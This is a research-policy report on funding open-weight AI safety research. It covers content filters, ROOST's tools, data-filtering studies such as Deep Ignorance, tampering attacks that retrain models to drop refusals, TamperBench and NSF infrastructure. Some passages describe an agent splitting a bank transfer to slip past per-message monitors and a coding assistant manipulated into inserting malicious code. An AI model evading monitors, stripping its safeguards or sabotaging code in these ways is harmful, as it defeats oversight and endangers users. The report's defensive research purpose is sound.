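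Their agenda has five directions: shared safety tools, better content filters, safeguards for AI agents, wider participation, and a broader idea of what counts as harm. For the first, the working groups listed existing tools by type of harm and by the stage at which a developer would use them. Child safety had some of the worst gaps. It had no open benchmark, and existing filters mostly compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they miss new images, including AI-generated ones. Some of the filters also require permission from the company that owns them.

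A content filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks the main model's inputs, outputs or both, and blocks anything that breaks a policy. François and colleagues compared twenty filters. Only one could process images, and thirteen worked only in English. Filters' mistakes also affect some people more than others. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words had often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. Other researchers found that it scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

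Developers can make a filter stricter or looser, but a stricter one blocks more harmless text and a looser one lets more harm through. François and colleagues want filters that developers can adapt to their own policies and that explain their decisions. Some methods need only a few hundred examples to build a custom filter, so a small team could do this kind of research, though not a study that needs 15 pretraining runs.

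Filters that examine one message at a time work poorly for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as booking travel or moving money. An agent might split a large bank transfer into several small ones, each below the amount that triggers a check. Each small transfer would pass, although a bank would have stopped the large one. François and colleagues therefore call for monitors that judge a whole sequence of actions. They also say that making an agent stop more often to ask its user for approval makes it safer but reduces the work it saves.

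Participation means involving people outside AI companies in deciding what counts as safe and in finding what goes wrong. Someone who speaks a language that developers neglect may notice failures that an English-speaking tester would miss. People could contribute examples to datasets, try to provoke bad behaviour, or report accidents. This requires organisers, translators and time more than computing power. It could also turn into unpaid work for the industry. Paying contributors would avoid that but might discourage them, since research on blood donation has found that payment reduced participation. The agenda therefore includes studies of what would motivate people instead.

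The paper also argues that common definitions of harm focus too much on the person typing the prompt. When a hospital uses AI to transcribe consultations and the software invents a treatment, the patient suffers, even though they may never have seen the software. Researchers studying such cases need access to the places where organisations use AI, which neither model weights nor computing grants provide.

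### ROOST and the tools it has built

Less than three months after the convening, part of its agenda had an organisation and a budget. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that began as a project at Columbia, launched at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord, the games company Roblox and several philanthropies. François's *Launching ROOST* put the initial funding at $28 million, while Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported more than $27 million. The money covers four years, according to McKay's *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*, or about $7 million a year. That is not far below the $10 million ceiling that Congress set for CAISI in fiscal 2026.

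ROOST often takes a company's existing software and turns it into a free public tool. Discord donated Osprey, which helps platforms detect and investigate abuse. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that by its first full release, Osprey was processing more than 50 million events a day on services such as the social network Bluesky. ROOST bought Coop from a company called Cove. Human moderators can use Coop to review suspect material and report child abuse images to the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one large, unnamed adopter estimates it will spend about 95 percent less on safety tools.

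Other releases address the convening's requests more directly. Participants had wanted filters that developers could control, and ROOST published gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI, an open-weight filter that judges content against a policy the developer writes. Participants had also noted that few filters could handle images. In 2026, ROOST added Mistral's Shieldstral, which handles both text and images, to its collection of open safety models. A partnership with the Canadian research institute Mila produced a filter for conversations about suicide.

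Most of this helps companies moderate what people post and say, which is different from studying open-weight models. ROOST adds to research capacity mainly by maintaining tools after their inventors have moved on and by letting outsiders inspect them. In November 2026 it also started an independent study of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. François (2025) wrote in *ROOST in Review* that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, remained unavailable after the organisation's first year.

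### How the priorities differ

The two agendas differ mainly in whom they expect to be using the model. A filter won't stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it, because that person will delete the filter. For a school that wants a safe homework assistant, the filter may matter more than tamper resistance, since nobody at the school is trying to retrain the model. François and colleagues cover harms that are already common, while Casper and colleagues concentrate on misuse that could be far worse but is harder to predict. Kevin Klyman of Stanford signed both papers. Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their agenda but say plainly that filters are valuable.

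The papers also take different views of openness. François and colleagues treat it as a way to make AI safer. Casper and colleagues expect a good outcome to involve both open and closed models, and allow that publishing some models' weights might enable serious misuse. Keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. Their agenda would help a government tell these models apart, because tampering evaluations measure what malicious users could make a model do, whereas a better content filter would give officials little information about that.

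The Columbia agenda is easier for a funder to begin. A small grant can produce a filter for a neglected language, and users will notice if it works. But the tool needs maintenance for as long as people depend on it. Research on tamper resistance can use up a large computing budget and produce a defence that somebody breaks a month later. That would still be a useful result, though Casper and colleagues concede that researchers may see such work as high-risk and low-reward.

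Both agendas include better ways to curate training data and more openness about methods and test results. Funding only the Columbia priorities would leave the government unable to judge the worst risks, while funding only Casper's would do little for the people who already use these models every day.

### Licences and missing safe harbours

Even a well-funded team may hesitate to run a test that could break the developer's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes this problem in research on commercial AI services. Companies said they supported independent testing but did not make clear which tests their usage policies allowed. Many researchers were wary of probing OpenAI's models, although enforcement was often lax. The image-generation company Midjourney changed its terms to threaten researchers with suspension or legal action for investigating whether its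 images copied protected work. Its terms included the warning "we're going to come find You" for users who knowingly infringed copyright.

An open-weight model's licence still applies after someone downloads it. A cautious university lawyer might read a licence's ban on harmful uses as covering tampering tests, which deliberately make a model more dangerous. Llama 2's ban on training other language models on its outputs would also have hindered a study of how flaws pass from one model to another.

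Some newer licences mainly restrict large businesses. Under Kimi K3's terms, companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while firms can use the model internally without restriction, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Terms like these should affect few university laboratories, but they don't give researchers a safe harbour, which would require an explicit promise about safety testing.

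Casper and colleagues report that some of the major open-weight developers that lack a consistent safe harbour also add legal language or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith testing. Many others welcome research, and some take part in schemes that reward people for finding flaws. Existing safe harbours have tended to protect people looking for security holes but not other research, such as studies of bias. A developer could write a broader safe harbour at little cost. If it worried that abusers would claim to be researchers, it could require testers to follow set rules and report what they find.

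A developer's promise cannot protect researchers from criminal law. In many countries it is illegal to possess or share sexual images of children, which makes it hard to build the datasets researchers need to test filters and models. François and colleagues found that researchers also lacked clear rules and legal protection for sharing such data. Only legislators can provide that protection, and they would have to do it without creating a loophole for offenders.

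## What one study cost: training models without dangerous knowledge

Safety researchers need money as well as permission to run their tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on data filtering, gives enough detail to work out what a serious safety study of open-weight models costs. The researchers tested whether a model that has never read about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it when someone later tries to teach the model about it. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with documents about the dangerous subject removed.

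Ten people at three institutions wrote the paper. The idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models. Her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training, with some support from a Cambridge fellowship. Stephen Casper, then at the UK AI Security Institute, led the attacks on the models and the comparison with other defences. Two of the Institute's authors also belonged to OATML, a research group at the University of Oxford. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, donated processors for developing the filter, and the company Prime Intellect dealt with hardware faults during training. The team ran its tampering tests on Isambard, a British research supercomputer.

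### Filtering 410 million documents

The team tested its models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, as a substitute for testing whether they could help anyone make a weapon. The questions are fairly harmless but overlap with what a weapon maker would need to know. They come with 24,453 research papers on the same subjects. The researchers who assembled the full WMDP collection of questions and papers, which also covers fields such as cybersecurity, reported spending more than $200,000 on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore started with expert material that others had already paid for.

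The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms. To make the list, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract terms from 15,231 of the papers and recheck them, then dropped those that occurred mostly in ordinary biology papers. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data. This stage cleared about 92 percent of the 410 million documents very cheaply, because it only involves searching for words.

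In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each remaining document for dangerous content. The filter deletes any that score above a threshold, which the team set very low to catch borderline cases too. A news report that names two viruses, for example, would fail the first stage but might pass the second.

The team also tried deleting everything the word list flagged. In a test on research papers and web pages, the list caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "strong" filter used only the list throughout training and removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but added the second stage for a shorter final phase, where it removed about half as many documents as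 the strong filter.

### What the filtered models had learned

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A little of the filtered models' text was repeated to make up for the deleted documents, so every model got the same amount of training. This lets researchers attribute differences between the models to the data, which they cannot do when comparing models from different companies.

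Measuring what a model doesn't know turned out to be difficult. Always picking the longest answer in WMDP-Bio would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and for 405 questions, all three still chose the correct answer. The team removed those questions and also ran a harder test in which the model never sees the four options side by side.

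| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some clues remained in the answer options. Filtering did no visible harm to the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading (last column), but that average could miss damage in a narrow field, such as ordinary virology.

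O'Brien and colleagues then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. The two methods worked about equally well before any tampering. The team then attacked the models by retraining them on the WMDP-Bio papers for up to 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, lasting more than ten times as long as the defences added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance of biology.

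O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, though they did not test how much material an attacker would need.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

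Filtering failed when the team put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, so a model trained without dangerous knowledge could still use that knowledge after finding it with a search tool.

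Circuit breaking did better here, because it stopped models from using the summary. Models with both defences were the hardest to attack overall. But when the team retrained the models and then supplied the summary, every defence failed, including the combination.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the papers without the model's help, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for questions that one summary can answer, but less reassuring when the model is a capable agent that can find and combine information from dozens of papers.

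Another experiment failed outright. The team had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the last phase of training, hoping that models with false beliefs would be harder to retrain than ignorant ones. The false papers often improved the models' scores, possibly because they taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well. Casper and colleagues' later agenda still lists this approach among its open problems, so publishing the failure may save another team the cost of repeating it.

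### The cost of a training run

Researchers can estimate the computing needed to train a language model before they start:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 additions and multiplications per parameter for each token. For one of these models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, that gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. If a GPU completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 16,000 GPU-hours.

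The team's own figure was 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The estimate is this close partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The processors repeated some calculations to save memory, which raised the multiplier from 6 to 8.32 and the total to 3.14 × 10²² operations. But they also ran about 40 percent faster than the estimate assumes.

The UK government's *new backing for open source ai builders* values 160,000 GPU-hours on public machines at just over £500,000, or about £3.13 per GPU-hour. At that rate, one run costs about £49,000. A commercial provider might charge more or less, and the public machines may use different processors from the study's.

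The study took more than one run, however. The published models required four main training phases and eight final ones, a total of 2.4 trillion tokens. That equals 4.4 complete runs, or about 68,000 GPU-hours, which would cost £213,000 at the British rate. The actual computing contract for all the training came to $476,000, or about £366,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. A higher hourly price, failed runs or unpublished trials could explain the gap. Neither figure includes the authors' salaries, the donated processors, the tampering tests or the $200,000 that others had spent on WMDP.

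Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83 percent as many operations as training one model. Its share of hardware time was larger. A complete filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 percent of the GPU-hours in a training run, although some of the GPUs may have been idle while CPUs searched for words. A team has to filter the data only once for all the models that use it.

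Attacking a model is cheaper still. At the British rate, 17 hours on two processors cost just over £100. Research on defences is expensive even when each attack is cheap, because a team may have to train a new model for each defence it tries.

### Ten times larger

The computing needed to train a model is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model ten times larger trained on ten times the data needs a hundred times as much.

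| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at £3.13 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,632 | £49,000 |
| Larger model, same data | 69 billion | 550 billion | 156,000 | £490,000 |
| Larger model, ten times the data | 69 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.56 million | £4.9 million |

These figures assume that the processors work as efficiently on the larger model, which is optimistic. The run in the last row would take the study's 128 processors about 17 months and cost around $6.4 million. That is almost two-thirds of the total fiscal 2026 spending limit for CAISI, the US government's testing body.

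Ten times as much text takes about ten times as much filtering, but the training takes a hundred times as much computing, so the filter's share of the cost would fall below 0.1 percent.

The same calculation gives the cost of comparing four kinds of harm at three model sizes, which takes 15 training runs. If the models have 0.69, 6.9 and 69 billion parameters, and the training data grow in proportion to model size, the five smallest runs would cost about £2,400 in total, the five middle runs £244,000 and the five largest £24 million. A university could therefore pay for the two smaller sizes with an ordinary research grant, but it would need a very different kind of funder for the largest.

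### OpenAI's test of its own model

OpenAI avoided most of these costs when it studied gpt-oss, because it had already trained the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing who could not build such a model from scratch. Even $1 million, the bottom of that range, is more than twice the value of O'Brien and colleagues' training contract.

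The company also had resources that are hard to buy with a grant. It used private biology datasets and the system that trains its own reasoning models. It also used o3, a stronger model, to insert errors into laboratory instructions for gpt-oss to find. Twelve biologists with doctorates took a new test so that the company could compare the model with experts. Further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

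After this training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from the tests that the model had not reached the "High" risk level in either field.

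OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could do. It did not try further pretraining gpt-oss on the biology documents it had filtered out, which it acknowledged might have made the model more capable. It did not retrain the rival open models either, so it probably underestimated them too, which would make gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. Outside researchers can attack gpt-oss, but they cannot repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly because the company kept the retrained models and the details of its method private.

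The two studies' results on filtering seem to conflict. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. One likely reason is that half the material is still enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. OpenAI's comparison was also rougher, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their data.

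### Tests that other teams can reuse

Both teams designed their own attacks, which makes their results hard to compare with anyone else's. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address this in *TamperBench* with a free toolkit that runs the same attacks and tests on any open-weight model. Their team, which included Casper, came from the University of Waterloo, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and several other institutions. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, supplied the computing power.

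The team tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the most harmful result, making 7,560 trials in total. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but gives incoherent answers is of little use to a criminal.

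Every model failed against at least one attack. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests, each model's worst result was above 0.74. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. Only one defence, TAR, clearly lowered the worst score, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

The toolkit also helps explain why inventors' own tests make defences look better than they are. A defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack of at most 64 steps. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence in that experiment brought any model's score below 0.82.

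A university that wants to test a new model can now start from working code. It still needs processors to run the attacks, and somebody has to add new attacks as they appear. Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that make a model refuse, so their results do not cover filtering, although the toolkit can also test filtered models.

### Would filtering work on the largest models?

Results from a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not hold for the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. After the team removed the easy multiple-choice questions, it scored 43 percent on the rest, while Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 percent. The filter therefore had less knowledge to suppress than it would in a commercial model.

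Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. Filtering already fails to stop models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and larger models may be better at using it.

Rathi and Radford (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. For some models, they removed whole documents from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. For others, they removed only the medical words and phrases.

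Both methods became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, the model trained without medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with whole documents removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

Their retraining tests are less encouraging. Larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the lost knowledge. Filtering still resisted retraining better than RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, and this advantage grew with model size. But at 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge after document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as after RMU, compared with 13 times for the stricter of the two word-level methods. Deleting whole documents may give less protection than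 O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest, although the two studies covered different subjects, used different attacks and compared filtering with different defences.

Rathi and Radford's largest model was also only about a quarter the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. The pair chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic researchers also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones.

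Small models have so far been a fair guide to larger ones for defences that rely on refusal. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion. These results provide little evidence about filtering, which instead keeps the model from learning dangerous knowledge.

Filtering may also come to reduce model performance more than it does now. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous text, when computing power is plentiful and data are scarce. The results suggest that filters that help small models may eventually do worse than no filter. If developers come to want every document they can get, a safety filter that deletes 8 percent of them will be harder to justify commercially. More precise filters would delete fewer documents.

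A direct test would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model at the larger scale. Training both with 69 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens would cost about £10 million at the British rate. Training them on the original 550 billion tokens would cost about £1 million, but models with so little training would be a poorer guide to commercial ones. A developer that already planned to release a filtered model of that size could run the test for half the price, because it would pay only for the unfiltered model.

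## A national infrastructure for fully open models

Few university laboratories could afford a £10 million comparison of two large models, or even the smaller runs that would come before it. A public funder could instead pay for a set of models once and let everyone study them. The United States is trying this with the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project (OMAI), whose models can handle images and other data as well as text. Its leader is Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014.

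The National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million over five years. Together, they average about $30 million a year, three times the maximum that CAISI, the government's testing body, could spend in fiscal 2026.

### Paying for models as scientific equipment

NSF's share comes from its budget for major research equipment, which also pays for telescopes and research ships. According to NSF, the programme that made the award funds projects too big for an ordinary research grant and too small to be a national facility. Unlike an ordinary grant, which pays a team to answer a research question, this one pays Ai2 to build something other teams can use in their own research.

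NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, describes plans for a suite of powerful, well-documented and up-to-date open models, with software for adapting them to particular sciences. The long-term plan is to offer the models and software to researchers free or at low cost. The award runs from August 2025 to July 2030, but by June 2026 NSF had formally committed only $18.1 million of its $75 million. The rest depends on later instalments, and the administration wants to cut the science agencies' budgets.

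Language models also become outdated much faster than telescopes. Researchers still use Pythia, a suite of open models from 2023, to study how models learn. But Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that the largest Pythia model does about as well as guessing on a standard knowledge test. Without updates, a set of open models would soon be a poor guide to the models people use.

The project also supports teams at the universities of Washington, Hawaii at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Ai2 (2025) named Cirrascale, a cloud computing company, to manage the hardware. The new processors went into service in May 2026, almost nine months after the award.

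### What Ai2 has released

Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's home page, lists eight pieces of research up to March 2026. The main one is Olmo 3, a family of language models that Ai2 released in November 2025 with their training data, code and checkpoints. Molmo 2 analyses images and video, and its 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on several important tests. Olmo Hybrid combines two kinds of neural network and in some cases needed about half as much training data as earlier models. The list also includes coding agents, a research agent and a model that reads text one byte at a time.

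According to Ai2, all eight date from before the new processors were running, and one dates from July 2025, before the award was made. The list is therefore only a rough guide to what the award has funded.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 published Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight GPUs (192 GPU-hours), which many laboratories could manage. The largest takes a week on 128 GPUs (about 21,500 GPU-hours). A trend line fitted to the four smaller models' scores predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points, so researchers may be able to try an idea on a small model and forecast its effect on a somewhat larger one.

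### The work behind a finished model

Before a developer trains a final model, it runs many experiments to choose the data, the design and the settings. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that this exploratory work in some cases takes up 82 percent of a training effort. Closed laboratories usually keep the results to themselves, so competitors and outside researchers have to repeat the experiments.

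If exploration takes up 82 of every 100 GPU-hours, the whole project costs about 5.6 times as much as the final run (100 ÷ 18). At that ratio, a £49,000 run like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study would involve another £223,000 of experiments.

Ai2 bases the estimate on its internal research and uses it to argue for the kind of project it runs. The estimate is also an upper limit on what sharing could save, because another team benefits only if it would otherwise have run the same experiments and if Ai2 documents the failures as well as the successes.

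### What training data and checkpoints reveal

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech wanted to know where a language model gets its social reasoning, the ability to work out what people believe, feel and intend. They chose Olmo 3 because they needed a model whose training data were public. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes the study.

They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a model's answer to a particular question. Olmo 3's training data contain about 1.26 billion documents, too many to check one by one, so the pair sampled 5.68 million across 576 categories of topic and format and added up the estimates for each category. They did this for four tests, one of social reasoning, one of scientific reasoning and two of factual knowledge.

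Social reasoning relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support conversations, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life. The other three tests relied more on technical documentation and science writing. Even factual knowledge of social science resembled scientific knowledge more than social reasoning.

To check the result, Matlin and Chakraborty made Olmo 3 unlearn the literary documents that had seemed most influential. Its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is good evidence that the influence estimates are informative, though it covers only one category and one ability. Training a new model without those documents would have been a cleaner test, but much more expensive.

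Someone with only the weights could have measured Olmo 3's social reasoning and looked for the parts of the network involved, but they could not have traced this ability to customer support conversations, because they would not have known that the training data included any. None of the four tests measured a dangerous ability. Applying the same method to one might help developers to build filters that delete less of the harmless text.

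A researcher can test the checkpoints saved during a model's training to find when an ability appears, or resume training from one of them with different data. Resuming takes far less compute than starting again, but the model has already learned from the earlier data, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the developer had filtered the data from the beginning.

### Computing time from the National AI Research Resource

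A laboratory needs processors to run even a free model. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers in the United States computing time, data, software and credits for commercial AI models. Federal agencies supply some of this and companies donate the rest.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. A team submits a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it. A committee with members from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months, and successful teams must use their time within 12 months. For smaller projects, NAIRR offers start-up allocations of up to three months, with a decision in two weeks.

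In January 2026 the federally supported machines available through NAIRR included five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-generation processors, though NAIRR's users share some of the machines with other researchers. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that projects in the early pilot had access to about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one computer in a cluster). Meta used the same number of GPU-hours just to train the Llama 2 family, and many of NAIRR's machines were older and slower.

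Donations have since added to this. The cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. That would be enough for about 64 training runs of the size in the filtering study. But donors can stop giving. Dahan and colleagues list the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

Demand has exceeded supply, although it is hard to say by how much. By April 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), but some of the remaining requests may still have been under review. Antypas, who directed the NSF office responsible for computing, added that researchers might have to form consortia to work at the largest scales.

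The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. In September NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre will coordinate the providers, run a national portal and train users. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators. The award of $7 million a year covers running the service, so the processors still have to come from elsewhere. NAIRR still had no law establishing it, though MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to do so, and the House science committee had approved another.

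Some of NAIRR's computing time goes to research on risks, and its priorities include the interpretability and security of AI. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal.

### Looking inside large models remotely

The largest open-weight models are difficult even to load. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each before it could run any experiments.

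The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models running on shared machines and lets researchers examine them over the internet. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it. NDIF offers models including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and researchers can request others, including checkpoints (*Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*).

A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with NNsight, a free extension of the programming library PyTorch. The code specifies which parts of the model to read or change. As *NNsight and NDIF* explains, NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF instead of running them straight away. NDIF carries them out while the model is running and returns the results, which lets many people share one copy of the model. For example, a researcher could record the activity in one layer when the model refuses a dangerous request, then alter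 that layer and see whether the model still refuses.

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow anything like this. They could do so with a design like NDIF's, because the researcher never needs a copy of the weights. NDIF is less suitable for tampering tests, because its builders designed it for running models, whereas an attacker may retrain one for thousands of steps.

### What the three projects leave out

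| | OMAI | NAIRR | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF funding | $75 million, plus $77 million from NVIDIA | $35 million for the operations centre | $9 million |
| What researchers get | Fully open models, with data and checkpoints | Computing time, data, software, training and credits for closed models | Remote access to the internals of large open-weight models |
| Main limitation for risk research | Its models are much smaller than the largest open-weight ones | Projects have 12 months to use their time | It suits inspection better than retraining |

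The projects work well together. NDIF uses NAIRR's resources, and a team could use NAIRR's computing time to retrain an Olmo model and its credits to compare the result with a closed model. But researchers have to choose between size and openness. Olmo Hybrid comes with its training data but has 7 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 has 405 billion and its training data are private.

None of the three provides a secure facility for hazardous tests. To find out whether an attacker could teach a model to help make a pathogen, a team has to collect dangerous material, train the model on it and keep both under control afterwards. NAIRR's secure computing environment is for analysing confidential federal statistics. Antypas listed demand for secure resources, mainly for work with sensitive data, among the lessons of the pilot's first year.

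NAIRR's rules could even hinder some research on risks, because they require teams to make their research products openly available. A university team that had deliberately made a model more dangerous would want to keep it private, as OpenAI did with its retrained versions of gpt-oss. The team would presumably need an exception, or permission to publish its findings without the model.

### What researchers do with open weights

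Public spending on open models rests on the common claim that they benefit research, but people seldom measure this benefit. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) tried to do so by reading papers for their CSET study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*.

They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and searched a database of scholarly articles for papers that named one in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers, about 550 in all. They kept the 258 in which the research required a model's weights, and sorted these by what the researchers had done. Many papers fell into more than one category.

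| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject with further training | 67% |
| Examination | Studying a model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, such as letting a model handle longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Expanding a model's general knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% |
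| Combination | Merging models, or joining a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing how models run on different machines | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models. Researchers had used the models in 129 of these papers, always by prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model through an API. Such access can also change without warning. During the study, OpenAI halved the amount of data that customers could upload for fine-tuning.

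Some of the work with open weights was about safety. One team made images that controlled a model's output more than 80 percent of the time. Another found the layers that mattered most for safety in Llama 2 and Mistral models, and edited them to make the models' safeguards harder to get around. Other work made models cheaper to use. A method that university researchers tested on GPT-2 in 2022 reduced the memory needed to process long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it.

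University researchers worked on 87 percent of the papers and company researchers on half. This fits the idea that open weights help people who cannot afford to train their own models. But, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, universities also publish more than companies do.

The study shows that weights make more kinds of research possible, but not how much that research was worth or what the same people would have done without the weights. The percentages describe only papers that needed weights, because the team excluded the rest. The categories record what researchers did to a model, not why, so they can't be used to work out how much of the work concerned risk. None of the eight model families had public training data, so the study is evidence for open weights in general but provides little evidence about the extra benefit of fully open models like Olmo.

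### What download counts measure

Download figures from Hugging Face are much easier to collect than annotated papers, and they show broad changes in which developers people favour. For example, a Stanford analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the site's most downloaded family of language models.

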